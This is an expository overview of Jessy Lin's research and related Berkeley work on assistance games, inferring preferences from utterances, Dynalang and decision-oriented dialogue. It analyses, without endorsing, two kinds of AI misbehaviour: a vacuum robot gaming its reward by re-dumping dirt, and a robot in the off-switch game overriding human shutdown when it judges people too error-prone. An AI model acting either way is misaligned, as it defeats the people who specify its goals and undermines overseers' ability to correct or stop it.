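# Jessy Lin's research on language as evidence of human preferences, and its case for alignment

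## Jessy Lin's work and the assistance view of alignment

Jessy Lin is an AI researcher who studies how machines can learn from what people say. Lin's papers tend to treat a sentence as evidence about what the speaker wants or how the world is, while much research on language and action treats it as a command for the machine to carry out. Treating language as evidence makes the work relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In one influential approach to alignment, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, the machine starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them from what the person does and says. Lin did a PhD at Berkeley under one of the researchers behind that approach.

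Before that, Lin studied computer science and philosophy at MIT and worked at the company Lilt on machine translation that keeps expert translators involved. Lin began the PhD in 2020 with the roboticist Anca Dragan and the language researcher Dan Klein as advisers. Lin was also a visiting researcher at Meta AI and later co-founded the company Engram.

Lin wrote on a homepage in the last year of the PhD that the goal is AI that makes people smarter and more capable. The obstacle, Lin writes, is that people "often don't know exactly what they want or how they want it done." Lin concludes that people and machines will have to work this out together, with the person supplying context that the model lacks.

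### What a literal reading misses

If someone tells a household robot, "Avoid the rug," the robot could obey literally by never moving again. Almost any human listener would see that the speaker meant something else, because a speaker who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. In this kind of reasoning, called pragmatic inference, a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why they chose those words over others.

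People can also misstate what they want when they write a formal goal instead of a sentence. In AI, the usual formal goal is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. Researchers write its unknown parameters as θ; for the robot, θ might record how much the person cares about a clean rug compared with a quick delivery. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook case in which a designer makes this mistake by rewarding a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot then earns the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

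An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function from the actions someone chooses. If a person always walks around a rug, even when walking across it would be shorter, a reward function that penalises stepping on the rug explains the detour better than one that doesn't.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in plain IRL as a route to alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the inferred reward as its own and try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the person's reward. The second fault is harder to fix, because IRL assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible while the robot watches, and watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how. The robot would learn more if the person explained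 the steps and showed it where the spare beans are, and if it could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Their alternative, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game played by a human and a robot. Models of this kind are called assistance games. At the start the human learns θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each possible θ is. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot is therefore trying to maximise a reward without knowing θ, and the human's behaviour is its main source of information about θ.

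The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot, as a small example from the paper shows. The human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02 immediately, while making one of each earns 1.00. But a robot that takes the choice at face value will treat two staples as a real preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.02 at first to show the robot more clearly what to make.

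The effect also appeared in a larger simulation, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations that collected the most reward with demonstrations designed to be informative, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition. The robot estimated the reward better after informative demonstrations, and lost less reward when acting alone. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the result measures the benefit of good teaching but isn't evidence that people teach this way.

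Uncertainty about θ also gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Asking is worthwhile whenever the answer could change the robot's next action enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The standard illustration of accepting correction is the "off-switch game", which Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described in 2017. According to CHAI's *Our People* page, the result is that a robot is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is uncertain about the value of the outcomes.

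For example, suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth +2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person allows the action only when it is good, the average rises to +6, because the person knows something the robot doesn't. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 would gain nothing by waiting.

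The argument's main weakness is that it depends on the robot's model of the person. In the same example, waiting is still better than acting if the person makes the wrong call less than 40% of the time. Above 40%, a robot that maximises expected reward will override the switch. If the robot overestimates how often people err, it will override a person who was right. Confidence in a wrong θ has the same effect. More data won't necessarily help, because if the designer's list of possible θ values leaves out the true one, no evidence can lead the robot to it.

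Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related problem with their method for computing the best pair of strategies. It assumes that someone can program both players to follow an agreed plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality" when one player is a person. Later work from the same group used more realistic models of people. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve the game that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Jaime Fisac, then a PhD student at Berkeley, and colleagues used models of teaching and inference from cognitive science. In their model, the human tries to be instructive without being perfectly rational, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting the human's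 actions.

These replies help only partly. A robot that allows for human error is less likely to mistake a clumsy correction for a considered preference. But it still needs an account of how people err, and the case for deferring to them depends on how accurate that account is.

### An utterance as a choice

The assistance game does not settle how to read any particular signal. People push robots away, switch them off, compare two options, give orders. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single recipe for all of these: treat whatever the person did as a noisy choice from a set of options, often a set that nobody wrote down. In its simple form, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

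P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in the set.

Here ψ, the "grounding", maps each option to robot behaviour. This is necessary because reward functions score robot behaviour, and the person's options may be sentences or button presses. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With this formula, the robot can use Bayes' rule to raise its credence in reward functions that make the observed choice likely and lower it in the rest.

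Switching a robot off shows how the recipe works. The person can either press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it grounds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing grounds to the path the robot was going to take. A press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the first path to the second, and the robot can use that evidence long after it is back on.

For language, the options are the sentences the speaker might have said. Each sentence grounds to all the behaviour consistent with it, and its reward is the average over that behaviour. In the "Avoid the rug" example, suppose the speaker has one of two goals. If the speaker wants coffee fetched without dirtying the rug, going round the rug scores 4, staying put 0 and crossing the rug −2. If the speaker wants the robot kept out of the way, staying put scores 4, going round 0 and crossing −2. The speaker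 can choose from three sentences.

| Sentence | Behaviour that fits it | Average reward if the goal is coffee | Average reward if the goal is a robot out of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | going round, staying put | 2 | 2 |
| "Stay where you are" | staying put | 0 | 4 |
| "Fetch the coffee" | going round, crossing | 1 | −1 |

"Avoid the rug" serves both goals equally well, so its literal content gives the robot no reason to favour either. But the robot can also consider what else the speaker could have said. With β = 1, a speaker who wants coffee says "Avoid the rug" about 67% of the time. A speaker who wants the robot out of the way says it only about 12% of the time, because "Stay where you are" serves that goal much better. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the robot should be about 85% confident that the speaker wants coffee. This calculation formalises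 the everyday reasoning about the motionless robot. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with the instruction "Do not go into the water", and note that for language their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model of pragmatic reasoning.

The example also shows how fragile the inference is. Removing "Stay where you are" from the list, as if the speaker had never thought of it, lowers the robot's confidence that the speaker wants coffee from 85% to about 43%, even though the sentence and the speaker's goals haven't changed. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved set of options is risky for this reason, and that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The designer has to guess what else the person might have said, which is a more specific form of the weakness in the off-switch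 argument.

The scheme can usefully combine different signals. If they are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply, so a demonstration, a shove and a sentence can all update the same belief about θ. The scheme leaves open how to learn, for real language, which behaviour fits which sentence, a problem Jeon and colleagues call a key difficulty. Lin's 2022 work on how people phrase flight requests studies this problem with real speakers.

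### Lin's ties to the Berkeley group

Much of this research is done at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group directed by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper. According to its *About* page, CHAI aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Assistance games are a main strand of its work, which Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, described as the study of how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions". That description would fit much of Lin's research.

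CHAI lists Lin among its graduate students with the dates "Fall 2020 - Present", though the end date looks outdated now that Lin has finished the PhD. Dragan, who co-wrote both the CIRL paper and the one on reward-rational choice, was Lin's adviser and a co-author on several papers, including the one on flight requests. CHAI also partly funded *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023 and introduced an agent called Dynalang. Its co-authors include Dragan, Klein and Pieter Abbeel, who also co-wrote the CIRL paper. Lin and colleagues did not present the work as safety research. Their impact statement describes the goal as advancing machine learning and singles out no particular consequence for society.

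The clearest intellectual link is in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), where Lin, Tomlin and colleagues cite both Berkeley papers in a single sentence. They cite Jeon and colleagues, along with Lin's own 2022 paper, for work in which agents learn from signals such as demonstrations, feedback or language, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for work in which agents explicitly optimise for being helpful. They describe their own interest as similar. The resemblance extends to their travel-planning task, where only the user knows the preference vector, which they too write as θ, and the user and assistant share one score.

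In that paper, Lin and colleagues draw on the assistance game for its account of how to be useful to someone whose preferences are hidden. The argument about off-switches comes from Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors. Lin doesn't rely on it when arguing for collaboration on Lin's homepage, but argues that people need help working out what they want.

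## Inferring preferences from the way people phrase requests

Suppose a traveller choosing among three flights says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," which is also the most expensive. A booking program can't tell from the choice alone whether the traveller likes expensive flights or put up with the price to get JetBlue. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that the phrasing helps to distinguish the two. The traveller could have asked for "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that the airline mattered more. A program that learns this can choose better next time, from a different list of flights.

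Older approaches miss this evidence. Instruction following only maps the sentence to a flight, so it can't guide a choice from a list without a JetBlue flight. IRL infers which preferences would make that flight the best choice, but it uses the words only to identify the flight. It therefore learns the same thing from "the JetBlue flight" as from "the expensive flight", because both phrases identify the same flight.

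### The model

Lin and colleagues' listener model applies Bayes' rule, as reward-rational choice does:

p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

Here u is the utterance, M is the list of flights on offer, and θ is the traveller's preferences, written as a weight for each feature, such as airline or price. The term p(u | θ, M) is the speaker model, which has two parts:

p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

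The first part, p_action, is the probability that someone with preferences θ would say u to get the right flight from this list. It assumes that the speaker first chooses a flight and then finds words for it. For the first step, Lin and colleagues use the noisy-choice formula from reward-rational choice, but set β to infinity so that the speaker always chooses the best flight. For the second step, they run an ordinary instruction-following model in reverse, treating a phrase as a likely way to ask for a flight if the model would pick that flight when given that phrase.

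The second part, p_reward, is the probability that the person would say u as a description of their general tastes. It doesn't depend on M, because "I hate long layovers" describes someone's tastes equally well whatever is on the list.

Lin and colleagues call the weight α the speaker's "nearsightedness". At α = 1 the speaker cares only about getting the right flight now, and at α = 0 the speaker cares only about describing preferences that will be useful later.

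The formula follows from an assumption about how preferences shape a sentence. They do so directly, and also through the flight ξ that the speaker has in mind:

p(u | ξ, θ, M) = α × p(u | ξ, M) + (1 − α) × p(u | θ)

Averaging over the flights the speaker might have in mind turns the first term into p_action. The second term doesn't depend on the flight, so it stays the same. IRL methods leave out the direct route from preferences to words, which is equivalent to setting α = 1.

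With repeated requests, the program's belief after one request becomes its starting point for the next:

p(θ | all requests) ∝ p(θ | latest request) × p(θ | earlier requests)

This assumes that preferences stay fixed. It also counts every request as fresh evidence, even when the speaker is repeating themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose the traveller above likes only JetBlue, only expensive flights, or both, with equal probability. All three kinds of traveller would choose the same flight. If the only available phrases are "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight", they identify it equally well, so p_action is 0.5 in every case. The invented values of p_reward below reflect how well "JetBlue" describes each traveller's tastes, and α is 0.5.

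| What the traveller likes | p_action | p_reward | Chance of saying "the JetBlue flight" | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.467 |
| Expensive flights only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

Adding the first and last rows gives a probability of 0.80 that the traveller likes JetBlue. The probability that they like expensive flights is 0.53. From the choice of flight alone, both would stay at their initial 0.67, since all three travellers would have made that choice.

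A second identical request, with a similar list, raises the probability that the traveller likes JetBlue to 0.89 and lowers the probability that they like expensive flights to 0.41, even though they have now asked for an expensive flight twice. That seems to me the right reading of the words, but the result depends on α. At α = 0, a single request would already have put the probability for JetBlue at 0.93, and at α = 1, no number of such requests would move it from 0.67.

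### The flight-booking experiment

Lin and colleagues tested the model with FlightPref, a game for pairs of crowdworkers. One worker plays a customer and sees eight weights for flight features, each between −1 and 1. The other plays an assistant who can't see the weights. In the first round, both see three flights, and the customer describes the best one in free text. In each of the next five rounds, with new flights, the assistant either guesses the customer's favourite or asks for another description. A correct guess earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking for another description loses 20. A blind guess loses about 58 points on average, so the customer has good reason to say things early on that will help in later rounds.

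The workers produced 2,568 utterances over 813 games. Some utterances applied to only one list of flights ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others described the customer's preferences at length. Many, such as "one stop that is short", did a bit of both.

The researchers kept 91 games for evaluation and had each model play the assistant's part, updating its estimate of the weights after every utterance. They drew 1,000 random sets of three flights and measured held-out accuracy, which is how often the estimated and true weights gave the highest score to the same flight (33% by chance).

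| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Full model (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Oracle that switches to the better of action-only and reward-only each round | 62.9% |

For comparison, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the other five, scored 60.2%. The paper's headline 12% gain is a relative increase from 52.8% to 59.1%, or 6.3 percentage points.

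The full model beats the reward-only model by 1.3 points. The difference is statistically significant, but its small size implies that most of the improvement over IRL comes from treating the utterance as a description of the customer's tastes. Knowing which flight the customer asked for adds little more on average.

Words help most at the start of a game, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, whereas a single choice among three flights is compatible with many different weights. Later, people keep mentioning the same features, but each new choice still gives some information about all eight, including how the customer trades one off against another. The full model's lead over the reward-only model therefore tends to grow, but it is statistically significant only after five or more utterances, a result based on fewer than 50 cases.

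Reasoning about the speaker seems to have improved accuracy more than adding the choice of flight did. When Lin and colleagues replaced the speaker model with two versions that predicted preferences directly from the utterance, accuracy fell to 53.6% and 52.7%.

Fixing α limits the full model's performance. An oracle that uses the true weights to decide which model to trust in each round beats the full model by 3.8 points, about three times what the full model gained by mixing the two sources. Nobody could deploy the oracle, because it needs the true weights. Without them, it is hard to tell which model to trust, since "i like the cheap jetblue flight" could express a general liking for JetBlue or just be a convenient way to identify one flight. Errors in basic understanding also hurt performance. The instruction-following model picked the right flight only 74% of the time, and a wrong pick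 feeds false evidence into the estimate. Lin and colleagues suggest letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it, which would remove this source of error.

### How far the result carries

Lin and colleagues assigned the customers' preferences in FlightPref at random, told the workers that these preferences were "fake" and displayed them during the game. The experiment therefore tests how people describe preferences they can look up. It can't show how well the method works when people are unsure of their own preferences, which Lin's homepage describes as the usual situation.

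Random assignment also made every combination of preferences equally likely, including those that favour high prices, and the model started from the same assumption. Real travellers mostly prefer cheaper flights. A model with this expectation built in could do better than the one in the paper, but a real customer who says nothing about price may also be relying on the listener to know that they want a cheaper flight.

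The reward was also linear, meaning that a flight's score is the weighted sum of its features. The preferences of someone who accepts a stopover only when it saves a lot of money don't fit this form. In the experiment, the true preferences always had the form the model assumed, so it didn't test what happens when preferences take a different form.

The choice of evaluation games probably makes the absolute numbers look better. The 91 games were the highest-scoring of the 813, chosen because the workers had communicated most effectively. The effect on the comparison between models is less clear. Good communicators may describe their tastes more fully, which would favour the reward-only model. The scoring rules also encouraged fuller descriptions by rewarding customers for being informative about later rounds. People typing into a booking site may think much less about future bookings.

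None of this undermines the basic finding that phrasing carries information about preferences beyond the choice itself. But I don't expect α = 0.5, or the relative usefulness of words and choices, to hold in other settings.

### Inferring how far ahead a speaker is thinking

An obvious improvement is to infer the speaker's nearsightedness along with their preferences. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) did this in a simpler setting in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the CIRL paper, was a co-author. In their experiment, participants advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick, and each mushroom's value depended on its colour and pattern. Participants could name a mushroom to pick (an instruction) or give the value of one feature, such as spots (a description).

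Sumers and colleagues model a speaker who wants the listener to do well over H patches of mushrooms, of which only the first is visible. The value of an utterance is

(1/H) × expected reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in an unseen patch

The fraction 1/H plays much the same role as α, but α mixes two reasons for speaking, whereas here the speaker has a single aim and describes features only because that improves the listener's later choices. In simulations, instructions worked best when the horizon H was 1. Descriptions worked better at longer horizons because they still apply when the recommended mushroom isn't there.

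The 99 participants who passed the checks behaved roughly as the model predicts. Across 2,772 utterances, they favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. The researchers then compared listener models by the average reward each would earn in unseen patches. A literal listener earned 0.79, and listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon. A listener that inferred the horizon from the utterance earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 earned by one that knew the true horizon. Sumers and colleagues attribute this odd result to participants not following the theory exactly, so even the correct horizon did not quite describe how they spoke.

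This supports an adaptive α, but the participants chose their utterances from drop-down menus that separated instructions from descriptions. The listener therefore never had to classify an utterance as one or the other, as it would have to with "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The researchers also gave the participants a reward function to work from. Combining free text with an inferred horizon would be a harder test than either group ran.

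### Preference inference with large language models

Lin and colleagues built their models on BERT, a small language model by current standards, and trained them on a few thousand utterances. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots start with far more knowledge of what people mean, but they don't necessarily combine evidence well.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on a version of the flight task without the descriptive language. In each of five rounds, a simulated user with preferences over four features picks one of three flights, and the LLM has to predict the pick. An exact Bayesian program reached 81% accuracy by the last round, while the LLMs mostly stopped improving after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, close to chance. Training it on the correct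 answers raised this to 61%, and training it to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, raised it to 76%. The best models in the study, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now well behind the frontier, so current systems may not fail in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their own flight preferences and then choose flights. Every model, including the exact Bayesian one, predicted these choices much less accurately than it predicted simulated users' choices, because people often didn't choose what they had said they wanted. The untrained LLMs did surprisingly well after a single round, probably because they could rely on common tastes such as a preference for cheap flights. When people's words and choices disagree, a system needs some way to decide which to trust. The 2022 model has no way to do this, because it mixes the two kinds of evidence with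 the same α for every request.

Another difference is that the 2022 model's beliefs about the user can be read directly, while an LLM's are hidden. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked for these beliefs inside the models from the flight study. The model trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The researchers could also read an estimate of the user's preferences from its middle layers, and altering that estimate changed its recommendations to some extent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check what a system believes about them.

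Other recent work still infers preferences from language but looks for an easier way to score it. Lin and colleagues had to compare each utterance with a fixed set of short sentences from their data, because nobody can list everything a person might have said. *Where and What* (2026), on recommending items in conversation, avoids needing such a set by comparing how likely an utterance is if the user likes an item with how likely it is if they don't. *LILO* (2025) instead has an LLM turn written feedback into judgements that one outcome is better than another, then fits a model that estimates the person's preferences and how uncertain those estimates are.

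*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations, which show a robot how to move, with instructions, which indicate which parts of the scene matter. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop and says "Stay away", an LLM compares the path with the shortest one and infers that the person means the laptop. The LLM recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time in a test with six simple preferences. It then marks which measurements are relevant, and training penalises the reward model for reacting to the rest. The method beat earlier language-based inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data. Combining the two signals seems to help more here than in FlightPref, perhaps because a short command leaves more for the demonstration to explain.

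A third group of methods produces preferences as sentences. In *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), an LLM attempts a task, compares its attempt with what the user did, and writes down preferences that would explain the difference. It splits these into simple parts such as "use emojis" and drops any part that the user's other examples don't support. *PREDICT*'s evidence is the user's behaviour or writing, so it doesn't interpret requests as Lin's model does.

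PREDICT's headline gains need careful interpretation. The researchers scored agents on a scale from 0, for an agent with no information about preferences, to 100, for one given the true preferences. PREDICT beat a simple imitation learner by 66.2 points in a grid game and CIPHER, an earlier LLM method, by 41.0 points in writing tasks. But the imitation learner scored close to zero, and PREDICT without its new steps scored only 9.3 points below the full version. Showing the LLM the user's past writing worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries. Combining the two worked best. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found the same with PROSE, a 2025 successor to PREDICT, which improved results by up to 9% when combined with past writing, compared with past writing alone.

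In PREDICT's writing tests, GPT-4o played the users and an LLM scored the results. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personal writing style, reports that LLM judges tend to reward well-written text whether or not it suits the user. PREDICT's judge rated each preference separately, which should reduce this problem, but a trial with real users would be better evidence.

Inferring preferences remains a bottleneck in realistic tasks. In *AdaptArena* (2026), web agents had to infer what a user wanted by using records of earlier browsing. The best succeeded on 15.62% of tasks, compared with 82.92% for agents given the true preferences. In some failures, the agent inferred the preference correctly but carried out the task badly.

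One response is to rely less on inference and involve the person more. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a system could use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) does this for investment choices, using a Bayesian method to pick the next question, though so far only with simulated users. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way for people to check what a system infers. After someone chooses between two options, the system lists in plain language what it would conclude from the choice, and the person can confirm or edit each conclusion before the system learns from it. A traveller could then correct "you like expensive flights" after the first booking.

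## Learning from statements about the world and from dialogue

The travellers in Lin's flight experiment always asked for something or described their tastes. People also tell an assistant facts about the world, such as "I put the bowls away." The right response to such a statement depends on the task. A household robot that hears this one while tidying up should move on to its next chore, but if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls from the cabinet.

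Many agents that use language learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that takes the words as input and improves by trial and error. Lin and colleagues argue that such a policy will struggle with sentences like "I put the bowls away", because the words and the best action may be only weakly correlated. The words are much more reliable for predicting what the robot will see: if it opens the cabinet, it will find bowls, whatever its task is. Their agent, Dynalang, therefore learns to predict the future from language, and separately learns how to act on its predictions.

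An agent can use several kinds of sentences to make predictions. "Wrenches can be used to tighten nuts" helps it predict what an action will do, and an instruction such as "get the bottle" helps it predict which outcome will earn a reward.

### How Dynalang learns

Dynalang extends DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a world model, meaning a model that predicts what an agent will observe and what reward it will receive. At each time step t, the agent gets one image frame x_t and one token l_t, which is a word or part of a word. A sentence therefore arrives over several steps while the agent keeps moving, much as a person can listen while doing something else. The world model has three parts:

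- The encoder compresses the image and the token into a code z_t, using a memory h_t of earlier steps.
- The sequence model takes the code, the memory and the agent's action a_t, and predicts the next code, ẑ_{t+1}.
- The decoder reconstructs the image and token from the code and memory, and predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.

Training penalises errors in the decoder's output and any gap between the predicted code and the code the encoder produces one step later. To close that gap, the model has to retain earlier words that help predict later images. If the agent reads "the book is in the bedroom" and later sees the book there, it can learn the connection even when the book has nothing to do with its reward.

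The policy learns entirely from imagined sequences. Starting from a situation in the agent's past experience, the world model and the policy generate 15 steps of codes, actions and predicted rewards. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow beyond those steps. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to high total reward. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in its environment, which supplies new experience for the world model.

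In the bowls example, the robot could predict that it would find the bowls if it opened the cabinet. Finding them would lead to a reward if the task was serving dinner but not if it was tidying up, so the same prediction can support different actions.

On the easiest stage of a game called Messenger, Lin and colleagues found that feeding in one token per step worked better than feeding in whole sentences, giving the words only to the policy, or adding a pretrained language model.

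### Results in simulated worlds

Lin and colleagues built HomeGrid, a small simulated house, as the main test of varied language. The agent sees only the nine grid squares around it and has 100 steps to complete as many tasks as it can, earning 1 point for each. There are 38 tasks, such as finding an object or putting it in a particular bin. Objects sometimes move, and the action that opens each bin changes from episode to episode.

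The agent always received its task in words. In separate experiments, the researchers added one of three kinds of hint: where things were or would be ("the plates are in the kitchen"), how a bin opened, or a correction ("no, turn around") when the agent was moving away from its goal. Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task instruction alone. R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a world model, made some use of corrections, which are closely tied to reward. But its performance fell as the language became more varied. Another baseline, IMPALA, barely learned the tasks.

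These results come from only two training runs per method, in a tiny world where a script generated all the hints. Dynalang was also much larger than R2D2, with 281 million parameters to R2D2's 27 million. The researchers found that enlarging the baselines didn't help, but the largest version they tried had only 37 million parameters. The difference in size might explain part of R2D2's difficulty, but it can't explain why hints helped Dynalang, since that comparison is between versions of the same agent.

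In Messenger, the agent has to collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding enemies. A manual describes each character's movement and role, and the roles change from game to game. On the training games, Dynalang learned faster than the baselines, including one designed for Messenger, and was the only agent to make real progress on the hardest of the three stages.

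Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with the published code and tested it on unseen games. It won at most about 4% of them at any stage. Unlike the original agents, this version did not start each later stage with what it had learned in the previous one. That may have made the later stages harder, but it can't explain the failure at the first stage.

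Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang needs an explicit way to connect each sentence with the character it describes. Their agent, LED-WM, matches sentences to characters using the characters' identities and movements. It won every unseen game at the first stage, 52% at the second and 35% at the third. Dynalang's training scores are therefore weak evidence that it can understand a new manual, as it would need to when a person explains something new.

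The most realistic test used 3D scans of real homes and instructions written by crowdworkers. Dynalang followed more of these instructions than R2D2, but it did worse than the best specialised systems, many of which learn from expert demonstrations. The test showed that an agent that learns by prediction can follow ordinary commands, but it used only instructions, so it did not show whether prediction helps with other kinds of language in realistic surroundings.

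Because Dynalang separates prediction from action, its world model can learn from plain text, with no images or rewards. Pretraining on two million short stories improved its later performance on the second stage of Messenger, where it also outperformed a version that used word representations from an existing language model. In another small experiment, the agent learned to go and look at objects before answering questions about their colours.

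### What Dynalang leaves out

In all these experiments, the environment supplied the reward, and the researchers had already decided what counted as success. In HomeGrid, the agent learned what "get the bottle" meant because the program gave it a point for picking up the bottle. In the navigation task, the program rewarded movement towards the goal and gave a large bonus for stopping in the right place. Dynalang learns what language predicts, including rewards, but it has no way to learn whose preferences the reward should express, or whether the reward matches what the speaker wanted.

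The flight-booking model infers the speaker's preferences but assumes that the program already has an accurate list of flights. A household robot would need to learn about both the house and the people in it.

Dynalang also has no model of why someone chose to speak. It treats text as another observation, like an image. A script generated HomeGrid's hints from the true state of the game, so the agent never had to deal with a mistaken speaker. It also never had to consider why someone mentioned the bowls, though a person might do so because they want help with the rest of the dishes.

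### Language-based world models in 2026

The field of world models has grown much larger since Dynalang. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat models that combine language with other inputs as an established family. They also list the buildup of prediction errors over time as a persistent problem.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested language-based planning on 15 datasets covering robot navigation, robot arms, 3D games and driving. Its agent generates 128 possible movement plans from an instruction, shortlists eight, simulates each one as video and chooses the best. It scored 63 out of 100 on new episodes from familiar datasets and 51 on unfamiliar datasets. Most of the benefit came from ranking the plans before simulating them. On familiar datasets, ranking alone gave a 53% success rate, and adding the simulated video raised it to 60%. The benchmark's language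 consists of instructions, so it doesn't test whether agents can use statements like the one about the bowls.

Prediction can also help agents that work entirely in text. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), Lu, Baijiong Lin and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of each action while also learning from reward. In a text-based household game, this raised a small model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9%. A larger model with a stronger training method gained only one percentage point, from 90.8% to 91.8%. Models still have trouble looking far ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes tests in which models predicted single steps on a computer fairly reliably but were much worse at planning a whole procedure.

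### Decision-oriented dialogue

Dynalang mostly listens. But often the person and the assistant each have only some of the information they need to make a good decision, so the assistant also has to work out what to ask and what to mention. Lin and colleagues, in this case Nicholas Tomlin, Jacob Andreas and Jason Eisner, call such a conversation a decision-oriented dialogue. The aim is to maximise

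R_θ(W′) − Σ C(m_t)

Here W′ is the final decision, R_θ(W′) is its value to the people involved, and C(m_t) is the time or effort that each message m_t takes. For a travel plan, R_θ adds up the value of every place and journey in it. Each value depends on features such as price and distance, weighted by the user's preferences θ, which the assistant has to learn, as in an assistance game.

Because of the communication cost, a question has to be worth the user's time. Suppose an assistant is choosing between a jazz café and a park. The café is worth 0.8 to someone who likes live music and 0.4 to someone who doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The park is worth 0.6 to either. Without asking, the assistant can expect 0.6 from each place. If it asks about live music, it can choose the café for someone who likes it and the park for someone who doesn't, for an average of 0.7. The question is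 therefore worthwhile if the communication cost is less than 0.1. If both places had Wi-Fi, asking about it would gain nothing, however much the user cared about it.

Lin and colleagues built DialOp, a set of environments for three tasks of this kind, and had pairs of people do the tasks to measure how well human assistants perform.

| Task | Decision | Who knows what | Average human score, as a share of the maximum |
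|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Match eight reviewers to eight papers | Each partner sees about 40% of the scores for how well reviewers fit papers | About 90% |
| Planning | Choose three places to visit in a city | The user knows their preferences; the assistant knows the places, costs and distances | About 90% |
| Mediation | Choose flights so that two travellers arrive at similar times | Each traveller knows their full calendar and how much each event matters; the assistant sees both sets of flights and the work calendars | Nearly 100% |

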